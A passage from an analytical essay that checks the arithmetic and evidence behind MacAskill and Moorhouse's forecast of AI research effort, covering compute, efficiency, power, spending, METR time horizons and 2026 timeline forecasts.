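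MacAskill and Moorhouse could fairly reply that a company can use its training compute to make models smarter instead of cheaper to run. In that case, research effort could grow much faster than the 8-fold growth in copies. But the 25-fold figure is supposed to be a cautious baseline that leaves out such benefits, so it can't depend on them.

The square-root rule gives 3.2, and so do the prices of open models on the science questions once the effect of cheaper chips is removed. The exact match is luck, given how wide the intervals are, but the two methods share almost no data and neither gives a figure near 10. Tadepalli gets a slightly lower figure, 2.5-fold a year with a range from 1.5 to 7.5, by averaging four estimates. Half of the weight goes to the 3.2 from prices, and the rest is split equally between three estimates from training: 2.7 for language models, 2.5 for image recognition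 and 1.09 for the language-model gains that don't depend on scale.

Chan and colleagues write that once AI research is fully automated, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". A 100-fold expansion takes two years at 10-fold growth a year, four years at 3.2-fold, and five years at 2.5-fold.

### Growth in inference compute

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their figure of 2.5-fold annual growth in inference compute on two rough calculations. The first uses the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If companies keep splitting their chips between training and inference in the same proportions, inference compute grows at that rate too. The second uses the revenue of the main AI companies, which was growing two- to threefold a year. If revenue doubles and each dollar buys 1.35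 times as much computing, inference compute grows 2.7-fold. They chose a number between 2.3 and 2.7 and thought it slightly low, because the Nvidia figure excludes Google's chips and older chips that companies move from training to inference.

It does look slightly low. Epoch AI finds that the total capacity of chips from all the major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies' computing power is growing considerably faster than the world's as a whole. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Research and training took more than half of it in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the amount left for inference grew more than fourfold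 in 2025. Some of that growth comes from OpenAI taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely.

Counting arithmetic operations also misses part of the improvement. To write each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The parameters can take up a lot of memory. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, fills 500 gigabytes. Chips have improved more at moving data than at arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's memory bandwidth for AI grows 4.1-fold a year and its computing power 3.4-fold, and that the number of tokens the world could produce with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold. For agents, which do long tasks and have to keep a lot of text in memory, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown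 2.6-fold.

Automated researchers would be agents, so the 4.6 may be the most relevant of these figures, although it covers only one year. Multiplying it by 3.2 gives about 15. This may still count some hardware progress twice. Gundlach and colleagues removed the gains in arithmetic per dollar from their price trend, but if chips improved faster at moving data than at arithmetic, some of the progress they credit to algorithms came from chips.

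### From 25 to 75

The higher figure of 75 adds improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason at length before it answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the threefold yearly gain from these improvements from an informal estimate in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This gain raises the yearly growth in effective training compute from 10-fold to 30-fold, and 30 × 2.5 = 75.

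The extra factor of 3 has less support than anything else in the calculation. If the 10 comes from prices, it already includes post-training, because the test scores come from finished models, so multiplying by 3 would count those gains twice. If the 10 comes from training compute, the square root applies to the 30 as well, and total growth is √30 × 2.5, or about 14-fold. Many of these improvements also work by making the model think for longer, which leaves less inference compute for other copies. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, at a much higher running cost.

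Estimates from finished models suggest that 3 × 3 is too high for software progress as a whole. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, combines the results of many tests into a single scale of ability. Tadepalli reports that models gained 0.30 points a year on that scale from better software and 0.27 from more compute. If training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, better software was equivalent to slightly more, about 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's summary, which has the same title, describes the work as an early attempt. A separate estimate, based on the length of tasks models can complete, is 3.6-fold a year, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

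### The growth factor under different assumptions

On current evidence, 8-fold to 15-fold a year is a better estimate than 25-fold for growth in the number of AI copies of a given ability. The lower end combines the measured gain in efficiency with MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure for chips, and the upper end uses the fastest recent estimate of growth in inference capacity. Even at 8-fold growth, the number would double every four months.

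| Assumption | Inference efficiency | Inference compute | Total yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only better algorithms make models cheaper to run (√3) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Tadepalli's average of four estimates | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.3-fold | 4.5 months |
| Square root of effective training compute | 3.2 | 2.5 | 8-fold | 4.0 months |
| Open-model prices without the chip gains | 3.2 | 2.5 | 8-fold | 4.0 months |
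| The same, with Epoch AI's estimate of token capacity | 3.2 | 3.4 | 11-fold | 3.5 months |
| The same, with Epoch AI's estimate for agents | 3.2 | 4.6 | 15-fold | 3.1 months |
| The paper's price comparison without the chip gains | 7.4 | 2.5 | 19-fold | 2.8 months |
| The paper's main figure | 10 | 2.5 | 25-fold | 2.6 months |
| The paper's figure with post-training | 30 | 2.5 | 75-fold | 1.9 months |

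## What do the moderate and rapid scenarios assume?

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect AI research effort to keep growing 25-fold a year for a decade on existing trends. They give two forecasts of the average over the next ten years. In the moderate scenario there is no software feedback loop and growth slows to about 12-fold a year, while in the rapid scenario a loop raises it to about 50-fold. Their table in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives these yearly rates, with the growth over the whole decade in brackets:

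| | Current rate | Moderate scenario | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold (10⁴) | 2.5-fold (10⁴) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2-fold (10³) | 8-fold (10⁹) |
| Inference compute | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold (10⁴) | 2.5-fold (10⁴) |
| AI research effort | at least 25-fold | at least 12-fold (10¹¹) | at least 50-fold (10¹⁷) |
| Human researchers | 4% | 4% | 4% |
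| AI growth compared with human growth | 600 times | 300 times | 1,000 times |

Multiplying powers of ten means adding the exponents, so the moderate total is 10⁴ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10¹¹, a hundred billion-fold. The yearly average is the tenth root of that, 12.6. (The current rates multiply to 34 and not 25, because the paper rounds the growth in effective training compute down from 13.5 to 10.)

Training compute could grow by an average of 2.5-fold a year over a decade even if it stopped growing partway through. If it went on growing 4.5-fold a year, it would rise 10,000-fold in about six years, and it could then stay flat for the other four.

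For the moderate scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse derive gains in algorithmic efficiency from growth in training compute, assuming that the two keep growing at their present relative rates. Training compute now grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so in the 1.53 years compute takes to grow tenfold, efficiency improves 5.4-fold (3^1.53). A 10,000-fold rise in compute is four tenfold rises, over which efficiency improves 835-fold, which they round up to 1,000. For inference compute, they assume the current growth rate continues for ten years.

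The rapid scenario differs only in algorithmic efficiency, where a feedback loop adds another million-fold gain and raises the total from 10³ to 10⁹. The million-fold figure seems to come from a comparison with people. By adulthood, a human brain has done the equivalent of roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a model as capable as a person might take 10²⁹ to train, or 100,000 times as many. They argue that the best possible algorithms would be far more than ten times as efficient as the brain, partly because people learn from so little data. If the best balance between model size and data is the same for brains as for AI, a person would need about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides.

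In the table, the loop is therefore assumed to close the whole gap and go some way past it. A more cautious approach, given in a footnote, is to treat every doubling up to the ceiling as an equally likely stopping point. If the ceiling were a million-fold gain, or 20 doublings, the loop would stop after ten on average, for a gain of about a thousand-fold. The rapid total would then be 10¹⁴, or 25-fold a year. All of this depends on whether such a loop would accelerate at all, and the paper puts the odds of that at about even.

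Both scenarios also assume that ten times the effective training compute allows ten times as many copies to run. Under the better-supported square-root rule, it allows only about three times as many. The moderate total then falls to √(10⁷) × 10⁴, or about 3 × 10⁷ (5.6-fold growth a year), and the rapid total to about 3 × 10¹⁰ (11-fold growth a year).

### Why 10,000-fold?

The limit on training compute comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, which was about 2 × 10²⁵. Electrical power is likely to be the first input to run short.

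Epoch AI works out the power from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta trained it on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But chips should be 4 times as energy-efficient by then, less precise arithmetic should save another factor of 2, and the run could last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

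27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6,000 MW, or 6 gigawatts (GW)

For comparison, a large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. Epoch AI expected US data centres to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, leaving 30 GW for AI after other uses. If the biggest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, it could use about 8 GW, spread over several sites.

The estimates for the other limits are higher but very uncertain. The last column of the table below compares them with Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Its training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, making it the largest that Epoch AI knows of.

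| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, in operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 to 600 times |
| Power across several sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 times |
| Chips (20 to 400 million H100 equivalents) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 times |
| Data (400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 times |
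| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 times |

The last limit exists because each training step has to finish before the next can begin, and beyond some point, more chips don't make the steps faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that training runs can grow by "another 10,000x", but Epoch AI measured that increase from GPT-4, and developers have already achieved part of it. Going from Grok 4's training compute to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be only a 400-fold increase. By the paper's rule, efficiency would improve about 80-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and total growth in the moderate scenario would fall from 10¹¹ to about 3 × 10⁸, which is equivalent to growing 7-fold a year.

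On the other hand, Epoch AI's limit is for 2030 and the paper's decade runs to 2035, which leaves five more years to build power stations. A run 10,000 times larger than Grok 4 would take 5 × 10³⁰ operations, 25 times Epoch AI's limit. If the energy efficiency of chips kept improving by 28% a year, the run would need about 44 GW, or 9% of the average output of all US power plants in 2023. This is physically possible, but the paper gives no reason to expect it.

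### The decade after parity

The first table covers the ten years from 2025, regardless of when parity comes. The conclusion about a century of progress in a decade depends on the ten years after parity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give a second pair of scenarios for that period. The last row applies the square-root rule to their figures and is not in the paper.

| | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
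|---|---|---|
| Training compute | no growth | 2-fold (10³) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold (10⁴) | 5-fold (10⁷) |
| Inference compute | 2-fold (10³) | 2.5-fold (10⁴) |
| AI research effort | 5-fold (10⁷) | 25-fold (10¹⁴) |
| AI growth compared with human growth | 100 times | 600 times |
| AI research effort under the square-root rule | 3.2-fold (10⁵) | 7.9-fold (10⁹) |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario has no feedback loop, and they say that growth in inference compute and efficiency slows "by about 30%". This roughly matches the fall in annual percentage growth, from 150% to 100% for inference compute and from 200% to 150% for efficiency. In the aggressive scenario, AI research effort soon matches human research effort, training runs still have room to grow, and a feedback loop speeds up algorithmic progress.

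Achieving a century of progress in a decade requires a 600-fold increase in research effort, or a 10,000-fold increase with the paper's allowance for slow experiments. The lowest figure in the last row, 10⁵, is ten times the larger requirement.

### Figures that disagree

Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. For the rapid scenario, the text gives a total of 10¹⁶, or 40-fold a year, while the table correctly gives 10¹⁷, or 50-fold. In the moderate scenario, effective training compute rises 10⁷-fold, and multiplying that by another million gives 10¹³, but the text has 10¹², an error that doesn't affect the argument.

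A larger discrepancy concerns the conservative scenario. When MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it with the 10,000-fold requirement, they write that AI research capability would rise "ten billion-fold" (10¹⁰), but their table gives 10⁷. The current online version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* still has both figures. They differ by a factor of 1,000, which is also the growth in inference compute, so MacAskill and Moorhouse may have counted that growth twice. The error makes the projected rise look a million times larger than the requirement, when it is a thousand times larger. Their conclusion still holds, but the smaller margin makes it much easier for other corrections to overturn it.

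The third problem affects the conclusion most. In the moderate scenario, training compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles each year. In the conservative one, training compute doesn't grow, yet efficiency improves faster, at 2.5-fold a year. This contradicts the rule that produced the moderate figure, which is that efficiency gains keep pace with training compute. Under that rule, efficiency wouldn't improve in the conservative scenario, and AI research effort would rise only as fast as inference compute, 1,000-fold over the decade. That is enough for a century of progress in a decade on the simple model, but only a tenth of what the paper requires once it allows for slow experiments.

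MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that the rule describes a period when people did the research, and that after parity a huge AI workforce would search for better algorithms. That seems reasonable, and expecting progress to stop completely seems too pessimistic. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain from algorithms appeared only as models got bigger. A decade of rapid improvement at a fixed scale would be new, and the conservative scenario depends on one for a factor of 10,000.

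### What if the trends fail together?

The cognitive science researcher who called the comparison with human effort inapt also doubts that the trends will last, partly because they depend on each other. Companies buy chips because they expect better models, so if algorithms stopped improving, investment in training and inference would probably slow too. The researcher also notes that many technologies improve very fast at first and then slow down, as the fall in the cost of genome sequencing did. The researcher saw possible signs of such a slowdown in 2025, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5, a large and expensive model, from its developer service after only a few months.

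If algorithmic efficiency alone advances by half as many powers of ten as the moderate scenario assumes, the total falls from 10¹¹ to about 3 × 10⁹. If training and inference compute also slow to the same degree, it falls to about 300,000. One disappointing generation of models could slow all three, so treating them as separate forecasts understates the probability of a joint slowdown.

Moorhouse agreed that one can't simply assume the trends will continue, and that GPT-4.5 had seemed disappointing. But he said the compute used for the main stage of training had grown about a hundred-million-fold since the transformer appeared in 2017, and the relationship between compute and measured performance had held over almost as wide a range. He argued that someone who knew only this should spread their guesses about when the trends will break across many further tenfold increases in compute. He added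 that progress often comes from a series of overlapping S-curves, so a new source of improvement can take over as an old one runs out.

The current online version of the paper is more cautious on this point than the June version, and no longer calls the moderate assumption conservative. It also warns that returns to larger training runs may be diminishing, with more of the improvement now coming from teaching models to reason, and that the gains from teaching reasoning must also eventually slow to the growth rate of compute.

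Investment has not stalled so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. The critic was right about the dependence, but for now better models are bringing in money for more chips.

Moorhouse's argument from the length of the trend has a weakness. Compute was able to grow a hundred-million-fold because the first training runs cost almost nothing, but the next few tenfold increases will take a noticeable share of the world's economy.

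### Compute and power by late 2026

Growth in computing power has kept up with the scenarios so far. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, almost exactly the rate the moderate scenario assumes for inference. Training compute for the leading models has grown about twice as fast as the scenario assumes on average, although companies have disclosed little about their largest runs since early 2025.

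The planned data centres are roughly on course for the 2030 limit of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI expects no site much bigger than Colossus 2, in Memphis, until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected that by the end of 2027 the largest site would be able to do more than 225 such runs a month. Over six months, that would be 1,350 runs, or about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in total. This is about a seventh of the limit, but at 3.3-fold growth a year the gap would close in under two years, before the end of 2029.

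Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, measured in powers of ten. Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027, because a developer that trains for too long misses out on newer methods and chips. Training compute would then grow about 2.9-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless companies used more chips to compensate.

AI companies seem able to get enough power for training. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimate that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. OpenAI had 1.9 GW in all its data centres at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 GW two years earlier, and its internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double digits" of GW. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an earlier Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW by June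 2030, more than any existing industrial site uses. That much power would be easier to supply if the work were spread over several sites.

Inference is harder to supply, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't apply a power limit to it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.9 GW was somewhere between 10% and 15% of the world's working AI capacity, which suggests a world total of about 15 GW. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of AI power goes to inference, so call it 5 GW. If inference compute grows 10,000-fold in ten years while chips become 12 times as energy-efficient (1.28¹⁰), inference needs about 830 times as much power:

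5 GW × 10,000 / 12 ≈ 4,200 GW

US power plants have a combined capacity of about 1,200 GW. Better chip designs could considerably reduce the power needed, but 2.5-fold growth seems unlikely to last the full decade without an enormous expansion of the electricity supply.

### Who pays for it?

Spending has risen even faster than Epoch AI expected in the spring. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on the year before. Most of this money now goes into data centres and chips. The companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, which would be a rise of about 37%. With chips giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, the companies could then buy about twice as much new computing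 power as in 2026, which is below the 2.5-fold growth in the scenarios.

The companies are running short of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's alone fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Weak demand is not yet the problem, since Microsoft trimmed its plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

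If chips improve 49% a year, spending has to rise 68% a year for computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, which is implausible over ten years. Starting from $730 billion in 2026, spending would reach nearly $6 trillion in 2030, about 5% of the world's current annual output. By 2036 it would be about $130 trillion, more than all of that output. Epoch AI reaches a similar view of the leading companies' fourfold yearly growth. Once those companies are using most of the world's AI chips, they could keep up that pace only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

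MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such an economic acceleration, but mainly after parity. Until then, an ordinary economy has to pay for the chips, so 2.5-fold growth in compute is plausible until about 2030 but doubtful for the five years after that.

Suppose spending on chips stops growing once AI reaches parity. This is probably too pessimistic, since AI that could do a researcher's job would be worth a great deal of money. Better chips alone would still raise inference compute about 54-fold in ten years (1.49¹⁰). If algorithmic efficiency also improves 10,000-fold, as in the conservative scenario, each chip can run 100 times as many copies under the square-root rule, and AI research effort grows 5,400-fold. That is nine times the growth required for a century of progress in a decade on the simple model, but only about half the growth required after allowing for slow experiments. If algorithms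 also stop improving, research effort grows only 54-fold, which is too little by either standard.

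## When is AI expected to match human research effort?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and possibly in a matter of years. By late 2026, some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. These forecasts are hard to compare because they refer to different milestones, and AI research is a much smaller field than research as a whole.

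### Three milestones under one name

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains three ideas of what it would mean for AI to match human researchers:

1. AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would (a footnote).
2. AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires (the main text).
3. AI surpasses even the best human researchers "in basically every important cognitive domain" (a later passage).

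Only the first compares amounts of research effort, so "parity" fits it best. The second and third are about what AI can do, so "full automation" and "superhuman research" are clearer names for them.

AI could reach parity with human research effort long before it can fully automate research. Suppose AI learns to do half of every researcher's thinking, such as reading, coding and data analysis, at negligible cost. People then spend all their time on the other half, and ten million of them do as much research as twenty million did before. AI has reached parity because it contributes as much as ten million extra researchers, even though it still can't do half of the job. If that half includes choosing which questions to study, full automation might be decades away.

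More generally, if AI can do a share *a* of the thinking and people have to do the rest, research effort can multiply by at most 1 / (1 − *a*):

| Share of the thinking AI can do | Largest possible multiple of research effort | AI research effort at most (human equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.5 million |
| 50% | 2 | 10 million |
| 90% | 10 | 90 million |
| 99% | 100 | 990 million |
| 99.83% | 600 | 6 billion |

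The last row gives the 600-fold rise needed for a century of progress in a decade. If AI reached parity by doing half of the thinking, the world would still be very far from that rise, and extra copies of the AI wouldn't help. The limits in the table are a little too strict, because researchers can reorganise their work around what AI does well. For example, a laboratory might run a thousand simulations instead of asking an expert which one to run. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument clearly requires close to full automation, not just parity in the footnote's sense.

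AI could also become able to do all of a researcher's work before it matches the amount of research humans do. If the first expert-level systems cost 100 times as much to run as today's, OpenAI's chips would supply only about 2% of the human total. At eightfold growth a year, AI would match human effort in just under two years.

### How long would growth alone take?

If AI research effort starts at a fraction *s* of human effort and multiplies by *g* each year, the time to parity in years is

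ln(1/*s*) / ln *g*

If AI research effort starts at 1% of human effort and grows 25-fold a year, it matches human effort in ln(100) / ln(25) = 4.61 / 3.22 = 1.4 years. The table also includes 8-fold and 15-fold growth, the range that the evidence on chips and efficiency supports best.

| AI effort at the start | 5-fold a year | 8-fold | 15-fold | 25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of human effort | 2.9 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
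| 0.01% of human effort | 5.7 years | 4.4 years | 3.4 years | 2.9 years |

(Human effort also grows by about 4% a year, which adds less than two months to any of these times.)

These times hold only if extra copies of AI can already substitute for whole researchers. AI can't reach parity while it can do less than half of the thinking. But once it can do the whole job at today's running costs, existing chips could probably run enough copies to reach parity almost immediately. The date depends mainly on when AI acquires the abilities it lacks, which we can't determine from trends in chips and prices.

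### The paper's dates and its evidence

MacAskill and Moorhouse became more cautious between versions of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In the June 2025 version, they call it "fairly likely" that AI will match the best human research "within the coming years". In the current online version, they change the period to "the coming decade or two". Both versions give two decades for full automation and add that it could come well within a decade, before training runs reach the limits on power. In a public reply to a critic, Moorhouse said the paper does not argue for "AGI [artificial general intelligence] by 2030". He thought it unlikely that AI would at least match the best humans at every cognitive skill by then.

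As evidence, MacAskill and Moorhouse cited how quickly AI had improved on tests. On GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4 did little better than guessing, and 18 months later the best models outscored people with doctoral training. On a popular site for programming contests, only about 200 active users ranked above the best AI. OpenAI's o3 resolved 71.7% of a set of real software problems. They also cited the RE-Bench result, where AI matched experts for up to four hours, and early results from METR, which found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. They wrote that if this continued, in three to six years AI would be able to do many month-long tasks.

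### METR's time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, so models released years apart can be compared. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the model itself takes.

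METR first paid skilled people to do a range of mostly software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. The length of each task is an average of the successful people's times. METR then gave the same tasks to the models and fitted a curve to each model's results. Written out, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

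GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had one of 50 minutes. The horizon therefore grew 1,500-fold in six years, doubling every seven months. Progress has been faster since 2024. Chan and colleagues estimate that the recent doubling time is about three months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates four months and Eli Lifland four and a half.

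Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, 200 times the horizon of early 2025, so reaching it takes 7.6 doublings. AI gets there in the summer of 2029 if the horizon doubles every seven months, around September 2027 if it doubles every four, and in January 2027 if it doubles every three. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the three-month trend to AI research projects that take people several months, and expect AI to be able to do them by mid-2028. The trend would reach about four working years by then, so their forecast is cautious by comparison.

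But the measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most. METR (2026) revised the test in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR estimated how long the others take. The revised set still had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, as METR acknowledged, which limits how well it can measure further improvement.

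Another problem is that the same proportional increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth before 2025 may have come from models passing through this easier range. Outside it, difficulty rises roughly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the finding is less of a reason to doubt later growth.

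It's also unclear how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace a researcher or even a programmer. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he considers necessary for automating coding from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% reliability. If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough, and now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

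*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest report. Its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

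These weaknesses matter because developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check. That works well for code and mathematics, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### Do tests measure research ability?

The cognitive science researcher who doubted the growth comparison also objected to using benchmarks as evidence of research ability. Psychologists check whether an intelligence test predicts performance on anything else before they rely on it, but few people have done this for AI tests. Models may have seen the questions in training. They often fail on harder or slightly altered versions of a problem, and their explanations may not describe how they reached the answer. The researcher asked why success at coding and multiple-choice science should predict ability across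 all of human thought, and said MacAskill and Moorhouse barely discussed this question.

The researcher pointed out that the best model scored 25% on a new set of mathematics problems and all the others scored less than 5%. The researcher also said that the only machine-learning system to have done a significant scientific task was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and isn't a language model. A third example was a survey of 11 occupations in Denmark, which found that AI changed earnings and working hours by less than 1%. The researcher expected AI's effects to take decades.

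Moorhouse agreed that good test results don't necessarily carry over to real work, and called this one of the main reasons people disagree about how fast AI will change the world. He offered three explanations for the gap between test results and real work: the tasks AI can't do delay the rest, models were unreliable on long tasks, and much of what experts know is not written down where a model could learn it. But he thought the best models had meaningfully broad abilities. If he had written a long list of varied thinking tasks before learning what language models were good at, he would expect the best models to do well on most of it.

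Some of the examples are now out of date. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) mention in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that a version of GPT-5 won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad later in 2025. Language models have also done research, including work on an AI safety problem that Chan and colleagues say was better than the human experts' work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own examples are also out of date, since AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, well beyond the four-hour limit from RE-Bench.

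The general objection has held up better. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study in which, according to its title, many AI solutions that pass a standard software test "would not be merged into main", meaning they would not become part of the actual program. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. These findings and METR's results on judgement suggest that the old tests were a good guide to whether AI could carry out well-defined research, but not to whether it could decide what to research.

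### What AI researchers expect

Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes discoveries. Fifteen separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because it is easy to produce many ideas.

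The interviewees at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher planned around the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every four months, and thought five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. That implies AI would reach 40-hour tasks in the spring of 2027. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the possibility of AI improving itself, though 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

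The two groups explained their disagreement differently. Company researchers said they had seen first-hand how earlier objections turned out to be wrong. Academics said that companies have investors to impress, and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a university career. Both explanations could be true, but they don't help much in estimating when AI will match human research effort.

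Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 of the 182 people they invited (14%), and they found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but we can't use them to estimate what share of AI researchers hold each view. The interviews are also more than a year old.

### Forecasts in 2026

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. It defines its milestones by the choices a company would make:

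- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task.

None of the three milestones is the point at which AI research effort matches human research effort. A superhuman AI researcher amounts to full automation of AI research only, while the last milestone is close to superhuman research in every field.

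Forecast dates have moved much earlier within a year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

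The main cause of the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the difference. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then tried several ways of forecasting a superhuman AI researcher:

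| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about research) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
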